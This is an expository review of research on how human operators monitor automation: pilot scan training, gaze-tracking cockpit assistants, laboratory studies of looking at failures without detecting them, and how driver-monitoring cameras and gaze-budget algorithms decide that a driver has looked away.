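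Trainers can also change where learners look without showing them anyone's gaze. *Display on Demand Method Increases Time Spent Looking Outside the Cockpit* describes an experiment in which 21 students learned basic flying exercises. For one group, the instruments appeared only on request, which made it harder to stare at them out of habit. The method increased the time spent looking outside, and both groups got better at following the instructor's directions about things like airspeed. The experiment measured gaze and flying skill, so it doesn't show whether the students would also have spotted more aircraft.

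Modelling examples have also worked outside aviation. In 2010, Litchfield and colleagues reported that seeing another person's eye movements helped people identify lung nodules on chest X-rays. Finding a nodule is closer to detecting a failure than flying an accurate approach is. But an X-ray doesn't change while someone reads it, and the reader knows what to search for. A pilot monitoring an autopilot has to keep checking displays that nearly always look normal, and a demonstration of where to look may do little to sustain that checking.

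None of the experiments with pilots tested whether scan training helps people catch automation failures. The best evidence, from Lefrançois and colleagues, concerns hand-flying, in which neglecting an instrument soon leads to a visible error. They tested pilots in the same session as the training, and the ten-month gap came before the training, so the experiment provides no evidence of how long the new scan lasts.

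### What an expert's gaze leaves out

Experts' scans depend on what they know. In a study of 38 French Air Force pilots, experts concentrated on pitch and power, which largely determine what the aircraft's speed and altitude will do next. A learner who copies this scan without knowing why the two readings matter together would get much less from it.

Experts also scan differently from one another, so it is unclear whose pattern to teach. *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* (Sarter, 2024) describes an experiment by Haslbeck and Zhang in which 51 airline pilots flew an approach by hand. Long-haul pilots mostly looked from the attitude indicator to another instrument and back, in a pattern like the spokes of a wheel. Short-haul pilots used this pattern and triangular ones about equally. Short-haul pilots who used the spoke pattern strayed further from the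 lateral path to the runway than those who used triangular patterns, but they followed the vertical path about as well.

The same pilot may also need different scans for flying and for supervising. In a 1978 simulator study that Sarter also reviews, seven airline pilots directed 73 percent of their gaze at the flight director (steering cues on the attitude indicator) during manual approaches, but only 52 percent when the autopilot flew. Their average look at it fell from 1.6 to 0.8 seconds. A pilot who learns a scan from someone flying by hand could therefore look too much at steering cues and too little at what the automation is doing.

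In *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness*, Mumaw, Billman and Feary (2020) argue that monitoring is "sense-making, not scanning". In their account, a pilot has a mental picture of what the aircraft is doing and will do next. She decides what she most needs to know, finds the evidence, compares it with what she expected and works out whether to act. Her eye movements depend on the question she is trying to answer, so training should teach her to ask good questions.

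In *The Effects of Training and Flight Director Use on Pilot Monitoring Performance* (2021), Billman, Mumaw and colleagues tested an hour of such training on 19 first officers from a major American airline. Each served as the pilot monitoring on two simulated descents before the training and two afterwards. The captain, who was secretly working with the researchers, made scripted errors, such as selecting the wrong autopilot mode, and relied on the participant to notice them. Other problems included a false signal for the descent path and a wrong altimeter setting. The researchers staged 15 problems and scored each response from 1 (clearly unacceptable) to 4 (ideal).

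In training, participants learned the cycle of asking, checking and acting, and applied it to a video of another pilot monitoring the same route. They had to describe what that pilot was doing, what he should have been doing and where he could have found the information he needed.

The average score rose from 2.80 to 3.23, and 13 of the 19 pilots improved. The time the pilots took to resolve problems successfully did not change significantly. The score measures failure detection much more directly than approach accuracy does, because a pilot could score well only by noticing a problem, understanding it and responding.

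However, no group flew all four descents without training. By the second session, the pilots had spent an hour with a captain who kept making mistakes, and that alone could have made them more watchful, as exposure to automation failures does. Pilots with the lowest initial scores improved most, perhaps because the training helped those who needed it, but some of them may just have been unlucky the first time. There is fairly good evidence that monitoring improved, but weaker evidence that the training caused it. The pilots were also tested on the same day as the training, as in Lefrançois and colleagues' experiment.

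Billman and colleagues found no sign that experience made pilots better at this task. Total flight hours correlated at −0.41 with scores before training, so pilots with more hours tended to do slightly worse, but the correlation was not statistically significant. If this holds for other pilots, trainers should choose the pilots they use as models by how well they monitor rather than by seniority.

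They also tested whether hiding the monitoring pilot's flight director would broaden his scan during the final approach. Pilots tended to spend a larger share of the time looking at the primary flight display, where the steering cues would have been, although some instructors expect them to look around more without the cues. Removing something that attracts the eyes therefore doesn't guarantee that pilots will look where the designer wants. The pilots may have needed longer to work out the aircraft's path without the cues.

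Researchers could compare the two approaches more fairly by showing some pilots an expert's gaze, teaching others what the expert wanted to know at each moment, and then giving both groups an unfamiliar failure. Mumaw and Billman suggest measures that would help explain the result. Researchers could briefly hide a display and ask pilots for its current value to check whether they had taken it in. They could also ask what an autopilot mode does, to check whether pilots would understand the mode if they noticed it. Correct control actions are perhaps the best evidence, because a pilot who takes the right action at the right time has probably noticed and understood the problem.

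### Cockpit gaze assistants

A pilot who has learned a good scan may still abandon it when something else demands attention. A cockpit gaze assistant, such as the tablet system by Fortmann and colleagues, tries to prevent this. A simple version works as follows:

1. Set the longest acceptable time between looks at each instrument for the current phase of flight.
2. Run a timer for each instrument.
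3. Reset an instrument's timer when the pilot looks at it for longer than some minimum time.
4. If a timer passes its limit, alert the pilot to that instrument. If several have passed their limits, start with the most important.
5. Load new limits when the phase of flight changes.

Designers can choose the limits themselves or base them on recordings of other pilots. In *Intelligent cockpit*, Lounis, Peysakhovich and Causse describe a database of gaze recordings from simulator sessions that they built as a reference for judging pilots' monitoring in real time. Their Flight Eye Tracking Assistant (FETA) compares a pilot's gaze with recordings of 16 experienced airline pilots.

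In *Flight Eye Tracking Assistant (FETA)*, Lounis, Peysakhovich and Causse (2020) tested the FETA system during approach and landing in a flight simulator. They report that it effectively redirected pilots' attention to critical instruments, but this doesn't show that pilots caught more failures. They also concluded that the system needed to take account of flight parameters to reduce unnecessary alerts.

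A gaze assistant can easily give too many alerts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that its designers set each limit so that only 1 percent of the gaps in experts' scans exceed it. A pilot who looks at each of six instruments 15 times a minute produces 90 gaps a minute, so even if he scans as the experts did, he will get nearly one alert a minute. Longer limits would reduce the number of alerts, but the assistant would then take longer to respond when the pilot really had stopped looking.

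Using flight parameters could help, for instance if the assistant mentioned a neglected airspeed indicator only when the speed was drifting. But this works only for problems that already show up in the readings. The Boeing 747 pilots who failed to correct a mode that would prevent their descent were cruising at the right altitude, so nothing in the flight path would have triggered an alert. Nine of them had looked at the mode label, which a timer would have recorded as a check.

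Pilots can also miss the alert itself. Sarter describes a go-around (an abandoned landing) from a study by the French accident investigation agency. The pilot flying was absorbed in setting the altitude and heading and did not notice on his display that the aircraft was climbing well past its target of 2,500 feet. He still did not notice when his colleague told him they were passing 3,000 feet.

Peysakhovich, Lefrançois and colleagues (2018), in *The Neuroergonomics of Aircraft Cockpits*, see alerts as part of a longer programme that would begin with airlines using eye tracking in training. Aircraft would later record pilots' gaze for accident investigators. Displays could then adapt to where pilots look, and eventually the aircraft might take control based on their gaze. This last step would be risky without a much better way to tell whether pilots have understood what they looked at. Even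 to adapt the displays, the system would have to detect whether a scan suits the situation, which Sarter considers the main challenge.

### Official advice on pilot monitoring

Regulators and industry bodies have published plenty of advice on monitoring, and Sarter collects much of it. The Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *Instrument Flying Handbook* describes several scan patterns but doesn't recommend one. In its version of the spokes pattern, a pilot spends 80 to 90 percent of the time looking at the attitude indicator and glances quickly at other instruments. In a rectangular scan, the pilot gives every instrument equal weight but takes longer to return to the most important one.

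Britain's Civil Aviation Authority advises pilots to keep flying the aircraft mentally while the autopilot is on and to check the mode labels after every change. It also advises them to use quiet periods to rehearse what they will need to monitor next. The non-profit Flight Safety Foundation makes 20 recommendations, including protecting pilots from interruptions and setting clear standards for monitoring skill. The International Air Transport Association wants airlines to adopt a monitoring policy and describe the behaviour they expect from crews. *Enhancing Pilot Monitoring*, a briefing leaflet from the international federation of pilots' associations (IFALPA), offers five tools for better monitoring.

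Most of this guidance is sensible, but it is hard to turn into a scan that an instructor could teach or test. Sarter found that it tends to describe the desired outcome and not how to achieve it. Experts also disagree about some specifics. An FAA team reported in 1996 that some manufacturers and airlines wanted crews to call out every mode change, while others thought this unnecessary and potentially distracting.

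The advice also has little support from outcome studies. Sarter concludes that researchers still need to establish how monitoring relates to pilot performance before they can set standards for it. Some evaluations of training measure only what pilots think of it. *The Sensemaking Model for Airline Pilot Training* (2021), for example, reports that 20 participants responded favourably to an online module based on the NASA approach, but their survey answers can't show whether they monitored better afterwards.

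Sarter held focus groups with 12 aviation professionals, who said airlines either provided no scan training or gave it only to pilots who had already shown poor monitoring. Instructors usually sit behind the pilots and can't see where the pilots are looking. The Australian airline Qantas was the first to build an eye tracker into a full-flight simulator, but as of 2024 Sarter knew of no American airline that used eye tracking in pilot training.

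One of the airlines she interviewed planned to collect enough gaze data to find scan patterns that go with good performance, and hoped to derive rules such as looking at the airspeed four to seven times during the final approach. But pilots who understand the approach better may both look more often and fly more accurately, in which case teaching the number of looks would not teach that understanding. A pilot could also make all seven looks in the first minute and miss a later loss of speed. The airline could test the rule by teaching it to half of a group of pilots and then staging a slow loss of airspeed near the end of an approach.

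## Laboratory evidence on looking at a failure without detecting it

Scan training and gaze assistants try to get an operator to look at the right place in time. That isn't enough if she looks at the evidence of a failure and doesn't recognise that she needs to act. The 747 pilots who looked at the wrong mode label and did nothing about it are a likely example of looking without detecting.

### Three ways a look can fail

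Suppose an autopilot should be holding 2,000 feet, and the altimeter reads 1,800. A pilot looks at the altimeter and does nothing. There are at least three possible reasons:

1. Her eyes landed on the altimeter while her attention was elsewhere, so the reading never registered.
2. She read 1,800 correctly but didn't compare it with the 2,000 feet she had selected.
3. She noticed the difference but discounted it, perhaps because she assumed the autopilot was already correcting it.

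An eye tracker could record the same look in all three cases, but asking the operator straight afterwards would help tell them apart. If she was inattentive, she can't report the reading. If she didn't compare it with the expected value, she can report it but doesn't know it was wrong. If she discounted the difference, she knows about it and can perhaps explain why she ignored it.

The remedies differ too. Less competing work might help an inattentive pilot, and a mark on the scale at the selected altitude would make the comparison easier. Neither would much help a pilot who trusts the autopilot more than the altimeter. That pilot needs a reason to doubt the autopilot, such as having seen it fail.

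Li, Li and Lyu (2025), in *Tracking the Unseen and Unaware*, sorted real misses in a similar way. Their 26 participants, postgraduate students, watched simulated air traffic and reported any warnings. The researchers separated the misses into warnings that participants never looked at, warnings they looked at but didn't report, and warnings they reported but misjudged. Gaze patterns differed between these groups, and a machine-learning model could distinguish the groups from each other and from correct detections with up to 80 percent precision. Because the researchers had used gaze to define the groups, this result is less impressive than it sounds. The signals were also warnings, so the experiment did not involve silent failures.

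Mind wandering is one reason people may look at something without paying attention to it. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, review studies in which people's minds wandered between 24 and 60 percent of the time. In one simulator experiment, pilots thought about unrelated matters more often when a high level of automation left them with nothing to do. People whose minds are wandering react less to what is in front of them and understand less of what they read. Gouraud and colleagues don't claim to know whether complacency leads to mind wandering or mind wandering comes first.

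People can look at a failure without detecting it when they have too much to do, as well as when they have too little. *Supporting dynamic change detection*, an experiment with simulated air traffic control, found that people sometimes missed changes they were looking at directly. A table of recent changes, meant to help them, made detection worse, possibly because it gave them more to attend to.

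### Accepting wrong advice after a complete check

Manzey and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on operators who check an aid's advice and accept it even though it is wrong. In their first experiment, 56 engineering students managed faults in the Berlin life-support simulation. Fourteen worked by hand throughout. The other 42 had one of three aids, which all diagnosed faults but differed in how much of the repair they took over. Each aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly over about two hours and then gave its first wrong diagnosis.

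Of the 42 participants with an aid, 18 followed its wrong diagnosis, and 11 of those 18 had opened every reading they needed to reject it. Only one of the 14 who worked by hand misdiagnosed the same fault, so the readings were clear enough for a trained person to diagnose it. Because Manzey and colleagues assigned participants to the groups at random, the difference between them is good evidence that the aid's advice caused most of the errors.

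Participants who rejected the diagnosis spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while those who accepted it spent about as long as usual. Manzey and colleagues infer that most of the people who had checked everything did not notice the contradiction, since noticing and considering it should have taken extra time. They also consider misunderstanding unlikely, because the participants were well trained and the readings clearly contradicted the diagnosis. They think these participants kept up the routine of checking but had stopped paying attention to what they checked, which they call "looking-but-not-seeing".

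The timing alone doesn't establish that, because someone who trusts the aid completely could notice an odd reading and quickly dismiss it. Manzey and colleagues accept that the first experiment was not conclusive, and in a second one they asked participants what they had seen.

The second experiment has the same number of participants and the same error counts as the one with 88 students that Reichenbach and colleagues published in 2010, so it is almost certainly the same experiment. The 2012 paper adds an analysis of individual errors. As soon as a participant accepted or rejected the final false diagnosis, the simulation stopped and a questionnaire asked which readings he had checked and what they had shown. The 11 people who accepted the diagnosis fell into three groups:

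| What the log and the questionnaire showed | Participants |
|---|---|
| Did not open all the necessary information | 6 |
| Opened all of it but could not report it correctly | 4 |
| Opened all of it, reported the contradiction and followed the aid anyway | 1 |

Three of the four who could not report the information correctly said that the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, which is what they would have seen if the aid had been right. The flow had been much lower. The fourth had opened two readings and could not say how they were related. The one person who knowingly followed the aid against the evidence had no clear explanation for doing so.

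Discounting was rare in this experiment, and most errors after a complete check involved a reading that participants had not taken in or had not compared. The questionnaire can't fully separate these two. A participant who says the flow was standard may never have registered the number, or may have read it and then inferred what it must have been from the diagnosis he had just accepted.

An operator who looks at a failure but doesn't report it may have noticed it and then forgotten it, though evidence from another monitoring task makes this less likely. In *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?*, experienced and untrained operators described what they saw while watching security-camera footage. They reported more of the unexpected events in a questionnaire afterwards than in their live commentary, which is the opposite of what forgetting would produce.

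Across both of Manzey and colleagues' experiments, 16 of the 29 errors came after a complete check. The proportion is uncertain because there were so few errors. Checks were also measured by clicks rather than gaze, so a participant could have clicked on a tank and looked at something else while the reading was open.

A supervisor who counted checks would still have had no warning that 43 percent of participants in the first experiment would accept the wrong diagnosis. During the two hours of correct diagnoses that came before it, participants opened about 93.5 percent of the information they needed, and this share did not decline. They gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, which was a sensible way to save effort. By any standard based on how often people sample information, they were close to ideal monitors.

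The readings for the most complex faults fitted two diagnoses, so looking at them was not enough. Participants had to adjust the system and watch its response to decide between the two. Those with the most highly automated aid usually opened the readings but tended to skip the adjustment.

These results are a problem for designs that treat gaze as a sign of awareness. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* (2025), for example, proposes using eye tracking to manage control-room alarms. The proposal relies partly on the eye–mind hypothesis, which holds that people are thinking about what they look at. This is often true, but a system that suppressed an alarm because the operator had already looked at the reading would not help an operator who had looked without taking it in.

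### Misses and false alarms

*Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* reports that participants overlooked the automation's misses much more often than its false alarms, although they spread their gaze about equally over the displays. The paper attributes the even gaze to system-wide trust, in which people judge several automated displays as if they were one system.

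An even spread of gaze doesn't explain why misses were so much harder to detect. Without an alarm, an operator has to work out what the automation should have marked, so she could look straight at a miss and see nothing wrong. But she may also have been looking at another display when the miss occurred, since equal gaze over a whole session doesn't show where she was looking at a given moment.

Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues (2021) made failures much rarer in *Near-Perfect Automation*. Their 73 participants supervised three search feeds for 40 minutes, during which the automation made only two errors, one miss and one false alarm. The miss was correctly identified by 34 percent of participants, and the false alarm by 67 percent.

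Eye tracking showed that participants who detected the failures looked at the centre feed for longer at a time, and moved their gaze to it more often, than those who didn't. Those who caught the false alarm also had a more complex scan pattern during the two minutes centred on it. However, one of those two minutes came after the false alarm began. A participant who had just spotted something odd would probably look around more, so the complex scan may be partly a result of detection.

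Participants' trust in the automation fell when they detected a failure and rose when they missed one, because an undetected failure looks the same as correct operation. Operators therefore overestimate how reliable their systems are. If a system fails once in 100 cases and its operator notices a third of the failures, she will think it fails about once in 300. A single failure can outweigh many successes in an operator's judgement, as the training experiments found, but only if she notices it.

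### Inattentional blindness under automation

Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something unexpected but clearly visible while attention is on something else. In the best-known demonstrations, people counting basketball passes in a video fail to see a woman with an umbrella, or someone in a gorilla suit, walk through the game.

Kennedy, Stephens and colleagues, in *Repeated Induction of Inattentional Blindness in a Simulated Aviation Environment*, tested whether automation makes people more likely to miss something in plain view. At NASA's Langley Research Center, 60 people who were not pilots performed the last five minutes of a simulated landing. A third of them only monitored, while automation controlled the flight path and speed. Another third steered while automation controlled the speed, and the rest controlled both by hand. About ten seconds before touchdown, a truck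 drove onto the runway. The screens then went blank, and participants answered a questionnaire about whether they had seen anything on or above the runway. Everyone then repeated the landing, and this time a small plane crossed above the runway.

| What the automation controlled | Missed the truck | Missed the plane |
|---|---|---|
| Flight path and speed | 17 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Speed only | 10 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
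| Nothing | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

On the first landing, people with partial automation did best, while those who only monitored did about as badly as those who did everything by hand. Kennedy and colleagues attribute this to workload, which was lowest under full automation and highest under manual control. In their account, people miss things when they have either too little or too much to do.

The second landing is more relevant to whether attention can be restored. Eight of the 17 monitors who had missed the truck noticed the plane, as did every monitor who had seen the truck. The monitors also rated the second landing as more demanding, which suggests that they were trying harder. Participants who flew by hand hardly improved, perhaps because they had no attention to spare. If so, prompting operators to pay attention will work best when they have too little to do, and busy operators need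 less work instead.

But after the questionnaire, everyone knew what to look out for, so the improvement reflects a strong hint as well as experience. The plane may also have been easier to see than the truck. And the experiment tested whether people noticed an intruder on the runway while the automation worked perfectly, not whether they noticed an automation failure.

Kennedy and colleagues did not report where participants looked, so some may never have looked at the truck. The runway was visible both on the screen for the outside world and behind the instrument readings on the flight display, which makes it more likely that participants had a chance to see the truck.

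Training and experience probably reduce inattentional blindness, but they don't eliminate it. *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a 2024 review, describes a simulated traffic stop in which about 58 percent of police trainees and 33 percent of experienced officers failed to notice a gun on the car's dashboard.

*Predicting Inattentional Blindness with Pupillary Response in a Simulated Flight Task* (Kennedy, 2021), a later analysis of the first NASA landing, reports that participants with wider pupils were more likely to notice the truck. Wider pupils often indicate mental effort, so measuring them with a camera might reveal more than recording only the direction of gaze. But pupils also respond to arousal, and Li and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which pupils were wider when people failed to detect something. Kennedy also cites several experiments on inattentional blindness in which people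 who noticed the unexpected object did not look at it for significantly longer than people who missed it.

### What drivers remember of billboards

Memory tests can also show what people take in when they look. In an experiment by Strayer and colleagues, people drove a simulator with or without talking on a mobile phone, then had a surprise test on the billboards they had passed. Talking did not change how likely they were to look at a billboard, but it made them worse at recognising the billboards afterwards. This is fairly direct evidence that a competing task can reduce what people take in without changing whether they look.

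*On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving* (Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi, 2024) used the same method to study automation. The 27 participants drove on a simulated highway for ten minutes by hand and ten minutes with partial automation, passing ten billboards with brand logos each time. They had not been told about the memory test.

With the automation on, drivers spent 42 percent of the time looking at the road and mirrors, compared with 65 percent when they drove by hand. They also looked at more of the ten billboards (5.8, compared with 4.2) and recognised more of those they had looked at (about 70 percent, compared with 51 percent). Jalal Eddine and colleagues conclude that drivers using automation take in the scenery as well as looking at it, which could make it harder to return their attention to the road.

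Automation therefore doesn't seem to dull perception generally. It may free attention that drivers then give to whatever interests them, which usually isn't an automated car on an empty highway. But drivers also looked at each of these billboards for longer in total (about 1.1 seconds compared with 0.8), which may be enough to explain why they recognized them better. The experiment included no automation failures, so it can't show whether drivers who remembered more billboards would have missed more failures. Jalal Eddine and colleagues describe the memory test as an indirect measure of attention.

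The averages also suggest that drivers took in some things without a recorded look. After the automated drive they recognised six billboards on average, at most about four of which they had looked at. After the manual drive they recognised 4.4, at most about two of which they had looked at. Guessing is unlikely to explain all of the extra recognitions, because drivers wrongly claimed to recognise only 9 percent of the logos they had not passed. They may have seen some billboards at the edge of vision, or looked at them for less than the 150 milliseconds the software needed to count a fixation. A gaze record can therefore underestimate what people see as well as overestimate it.

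### Does a longer look lead to detection?

People who detect failures often look longer or more often at the relevant display, but it is unclear whether the looking causes the detection. An operator who suspects a problem will keep looking at it, so a long look may result from having partly noticed the failure already. Making other operators look longer might therefore not help them detect failures.

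Manzey and colleagues' timing data suggest that a habit of looking longer does not explain why some participants caught the aid's false diagnosis. While the aid was right, those participants spent no longer on each reading than the ones who would later accept the false diagnosis. The difference appeared only when the readings contradicted the aid, but a habit should have been visible earlier.

Trust could also affect both how often operators look and whether they detect a failure. The review *Measurement of Trust in Automation* reports that people monitor automation less the more they trust it. Someone who distrusts a system may look at it more often and be readier to interpret an odd reading as a failure. Making a trusting operator look as often would not change how readily they interpret the reading that way. Skill poses the same problem, since people who understand a system well know both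 where to look and what a wrong value means.

### Assigning looks at random

Researchers could settle this with an experiment that randomly assigns who looks at a failure. Participants would supervise reliable automation while doing a manual task. At occasional tones, they would read aloud a small digit printed beside one of the gauges. The tones would direct them to healthy gauges just as often as to failing ones, so participants couldn't use the tones to find failures. When the session's one silent failure occurred, half of the participants would read a digit beside the failing gauge and half would read one elsewhere. The researchers would confirm where participants looked with an eye tracker and record who detected the failure.

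Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40 percent of the people told to look elsewhere look at the failing gauge anyway. Of these, 70 percent detect the failure, compared with 10 percent of those who don't look, so the group detects 34 percent overall. Comparing lookers with non-lookers suggests that looking raises detection by 60 percentage points. Suppose also that 90 percent of the people told to look at the failing gauge do so, and that this group detects 44 percent. The instruction has raised looking by 50 points and detection by 10, so each additional look raises the chance of detection by only about 20 points. The rest of the apparent benefit came from differences between the people who looked without being told to and those who didn't.

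The comparison has to include everyone in each group, even those who didn't follow the instruction, because leaving them out would bring back the original problem. Each person can meet only one failure, since the first changes how people monitor, so an effect of this size would require roughly 370 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result.

More groups could show which step fails between looking at the gauge and acting on what it shows. Reading a digit beside the gauge brings the eyes there but may take attention away from the gauge's reading. A third group could therefore read out the gauge's value, and a fourth could read out the value and say whether it was within its normal range. If detection improved only when people read out the value, inattention would be the main problem. If it improved only when they also judged the value, the missing step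 would be comparing the value with its normal range. Some people in the fourth group might discount what they saw, saying that the value was out of range but leaving the automation running.

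## How a driver-monitoring camera decides that a driver has looked away

Nobody can pause a real drive to ask the driver what she has just seen, so a driver monitoring system has to infer her attention only from her eyes, head or hands. The kind of inattention it can detect depends on which of these it measures.

### From an infrared image to an alert

A camera system typically works like this:

1. A small camera near the steering wheel, the central screen or the windscreen pillar films the driver's face in infrared light. People can't see infrared, so the system can light the face at night without dazzling the driver.
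2. Software finds the face in each image, and then the eyes.
3. It estimates which way the head points and, if the eyes are clear enough, which way they point.
4. It matches that direction to a zone of the cabin. The research dataset *Synthetic distracted driving (SynDD1) dataset for analyzing distracted behaviors* has eleven zones, including the forward window, the speedometer, three mirrors and the blind spots.
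5. A timer runs while the driver looks at a zone that doesn't count as the road.
6. When the timer reaches its limit, the system gives an alert, usually a sound with a message or symbol.
7. If the driver still doesn't look back, the system escalates, in some cars as far as a lockout.

Eyes are smaller than heads and harder to track, so some systems track only the head. David Zuby of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, told Autonomous Vehicle International that this is a problem because a driver can face forward while looking at a phone. Seeing Machines' *European NCAP Driver State Monitoring Protocols* (2026), a summary of a 2023 study of everyday driving, reports that drivers looked away with their eyes alone more often than by turning their heads. A head-only system would therefore miss a large share of the times drivers look away. Seeing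 Machines sells eye-tracking systems, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but Zuby describes the same weakness.

Even a system that tracks the eyes sometimes can't detect them. A report from the European Commission describes the usual solution as relying on the eyes when they are visible and on the head when they aren't. When the system switches to the head, it can become less accurate even if the driver does nothing differently.

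Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates the safety of new cars, awards points to cars that warn a driver whose single look away lasts three to four seconds, according to its *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026). If the driver's gaze doesn't return to the road within three seconds of the warning, the system may classify the driver as unresponsive. The programme's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) tests the car's response by having a driver stare at his lap for at least 14 seconds, while the car gives a further warning and then stops or slows to a very low speed.

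Euro NCAP also awards points if the car makes its collision warning or emergency braking more sensitive within a second of the driver looking away. This could prevent a crash even if the driver never notices the danger, but only if the car's sensors detect it.

### Inferring attention from the hands

Older and simpler systems use sensors in the steering. A torque sensor measures the twisting force on the wheel, which even the weight of a resting hand produces, and a touch sensor detects contact with the rim. Neither can detect whether a driver holding the wheel is watching the road or reading a message.

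Mersinger and Chaparro (2022), in *Semi-Autonomous Vehicle Crashes*, report that Tesla then relied on steering torque, while General Motors' Super Cruise used a camera to monitor the position of the driver's head. AAA (2022), the American motoring organisation, tested both kinds of system on the road. Its drivers took their hands off the wheel and either looked down with their heads facing forward or turned away from the road. When they looked down, the camera systems alerted them an average of 50 seconds sooner than the steering systems did. Autoblog (2022) reports that the cameras in a Cadillac and a Subaru took just under 10 seconds to alert the driver, while the steering sensors in a Hyundai and a Tesla took nearly a minute, during which a car at 65 mph travels almost a mile.

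This comparison probably favors the steering sensors, because the drivers had let go of the wheel. If they had kept a hand on it, the sensors would have been unlikely to give any alert. Drivers can also deliberately fool some monitoring systems. ADAC, the German motoring club, reports that this was possible with the steering-wheel sensors in many cars.

Hand sensors may still measure something useful, because contact with the wheel seems to keep drivers ready to steer, as in the Delft experiment with the fallen tree.

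### A time limit or a budget

The simplest rule for a camera is to limit how long any single look away can last, with a timer that resets whenever the driver looks back. This rule misses drivers who look away often but briefly. In the 2018 experiment by Cabrall and colleagues, some drivers looked back and forth between the CD task and the road so quickly that the automation never took over.

*Comparison of Two Eye-Gaze Based Real-Time Driver Distraction Detection Algorithms*, by Kircher, Ahlstrom and Kircher, describes AttenD, an algorithm from the Swedish National Road and Transport Research Institute. AttenD gives the driver a two-second buffer, which drains while she looks away and refills while she looks at the road. Refilling starts only after she has looked back for 0.1 seconds, to allow for the time her eyes and mind need to readjust. Looking at the mirrors or speedometer doesn't drain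 the buffer for the first second. If the buffer reaches zero, the algorithm classifies her as distracted. It warns her only if the car is going faster than 50 km/h and she isn't indicating, braking or steering sharply.

Suppose a driver is reading a message, and repeatedly looks at her phone for 1.2 seconds and at the road for 0.6 seconds. If the budget refills as fast as it drains, it changes as follows:

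| Time | Where she looks | Budget at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0–1.2 s | Phone | 0.8 s |
| 1.2–1.8 s | Road | 1.3 s |
| 1.8–3.0 s | Phone | 0.1 s |
| 3.0–3.6 s | Road | 0.6 s |
| 3.6–4.2 s | Phone | 0 s |

AttenD classifies the driver as distracted after 4.2 seconds. A three-second limit on single looks away from the road would never do so, however long she kept reading, because none of her looks lasts more than 1.2 seconds.

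Euro NCAP has another way to catch divided attention. It counts a total of 10 seconds of looking away within 30 seconds, and according to Seeing Machines, the count restarts only after the driver has looked at the road for two seconds. Car makers may use other methods, and the choice affects which drivers get a warning:

| Pattern of looking | Three-second limit | AttenD | 10 seconds in 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
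| 1.2 s away, 0.6 s back, repeated | Never | After 4.2 s | After 14.8 s |
| 1.0 s away, 1.2 s back, repeated | Never | Never | After 20.8 s |
| One look away of 2.5 s | Never | After 2.0 s | Never |

In the middle row, the driver looks away nearly half the time, but each look at the road refills the budget. Whether this counts as inattention depends on how much she takes in in 1.2 seconds, which must vary with the traffic.

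A single budget also tracks only attention to the road ahead, so it would stay full even if a driver never checked her mirrors while joining a motorway. *Towards a Context-Dependent Multi-Buffer Driver Distraction Detection Algorithm* proposes a second version, AttenD2.0, with several budgets. As *Survey and Synthesis of State of the Art in Driver Monitoring* explains, each budget belongs to something the driver should check, such as a mirror or a side window. It drains while she looks elsewhere, at a speed that can depend on the situation, and she counts as inattentive if any budget runs out. This is closer to the idea of sampling each source as often as the situation requires, although the system needs a way to determine what the situation requires.

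Kircher and colleagues tested the original AttenD with seven people, who drove an instrumented car for about ten days with the warnings off and then three weeks with them on. The warning was a vibration in the seat. On average, each person drove about 4,350 km and received 564 warnings, or roughly one every 8 km. They looked back at the road no faster when the seat vibrated than when the system only logged the event. The sample was too small for statistical tests, and a different alert might have worked better. But perhaps most drivers were about to look back anyway, in which case even an accurate warning would have made little difference.

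### Accuracy and false alarms

A shorter limit on how long a driver can look away before an alert catches more dangerous looks but also interrupts more harmless ones. *In-depth Analysis of Crash Risk Associated with Eyes-off-road Duration* (Han, Guo and Klauer, 2023) estimates this trade-off from recordings of everyday driving in America. A limit of 2.7 seconds would have produced one alert every 11 minutes of normal driving, and a limit of 3.7 seconds one every 40 minutes. For a driver with an hour's commute each way, that is about 11 alerts a day with the shorter limit and three with the longer one. Han and colleagues recommend a shorter limit at junctions, where looking away was riskiest.

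On Han and colleagues' figures, a three-second limit should produce an alert at least every 40 minutes. Seeing Machines reports only one look of three seconds or longer every 1.1 hours. Different drivers, roads and definitions could explain the gap, so a car maker can't predict the alert rate from the time limit alone. The rate also depends on whether the system can distinguish looks at the mirrors from looks at a phone. Seeing Machines estimates that a system that can't would almost triple its overall alert rate if it also warned about repeated short glances.

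The British magazine What Car? road-tested six new models for *Driver monitoring systems 2025* (2025). On a ten-mile lap with the driver concentrating on the road, four cars gave no false alerts, the MG HS gave two and the Leapmotor C10 gave three. The Leapmotor gave one of its alerts while the driver was looking straight ahead, and each of these two cars gave one while he was reading a different warning on the instrument panel.

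On a second lap, the driver deliberately looked away for up to five seconds. Most alerts came after three or four seconds, much sooner than in AAA's 2022 test, though the methods differed. The Leapmotor gave no alert when he looked at the touchscreen or down at his lap for three seconds. The Mazda CX-80 also gave no alert when he looked at the touchscreen for that long, and What Car? praised it for not bothering the driver. Each condition was tested on only one lap, so the test can show that the systems differ but can't establish an error rate for any of them.

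Drivers' own reports are even less reliable. For *Subaru drivers' experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system*, Cox, Teoh and Cicchino (2025) surveyed 3,475 owners of cars with an infrared camera that also works in ordinary driving. Nine percent thought the system had failed to alert them when it could have. Many more described alerts they considered false, but 37 percent of those drivers said they had been adjusting or looking at the navigation, radio or climate controls, which the system should detect. Only 1.7 percent of the owners Subaru contacted completed the survey.

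### Darkness, sunglasses and masks

Darkness seems to be the easiest of these problems. AAA found that when drivers looked down, the camera systems had the same advantage at night as during the day, as one would expect with infrared light.

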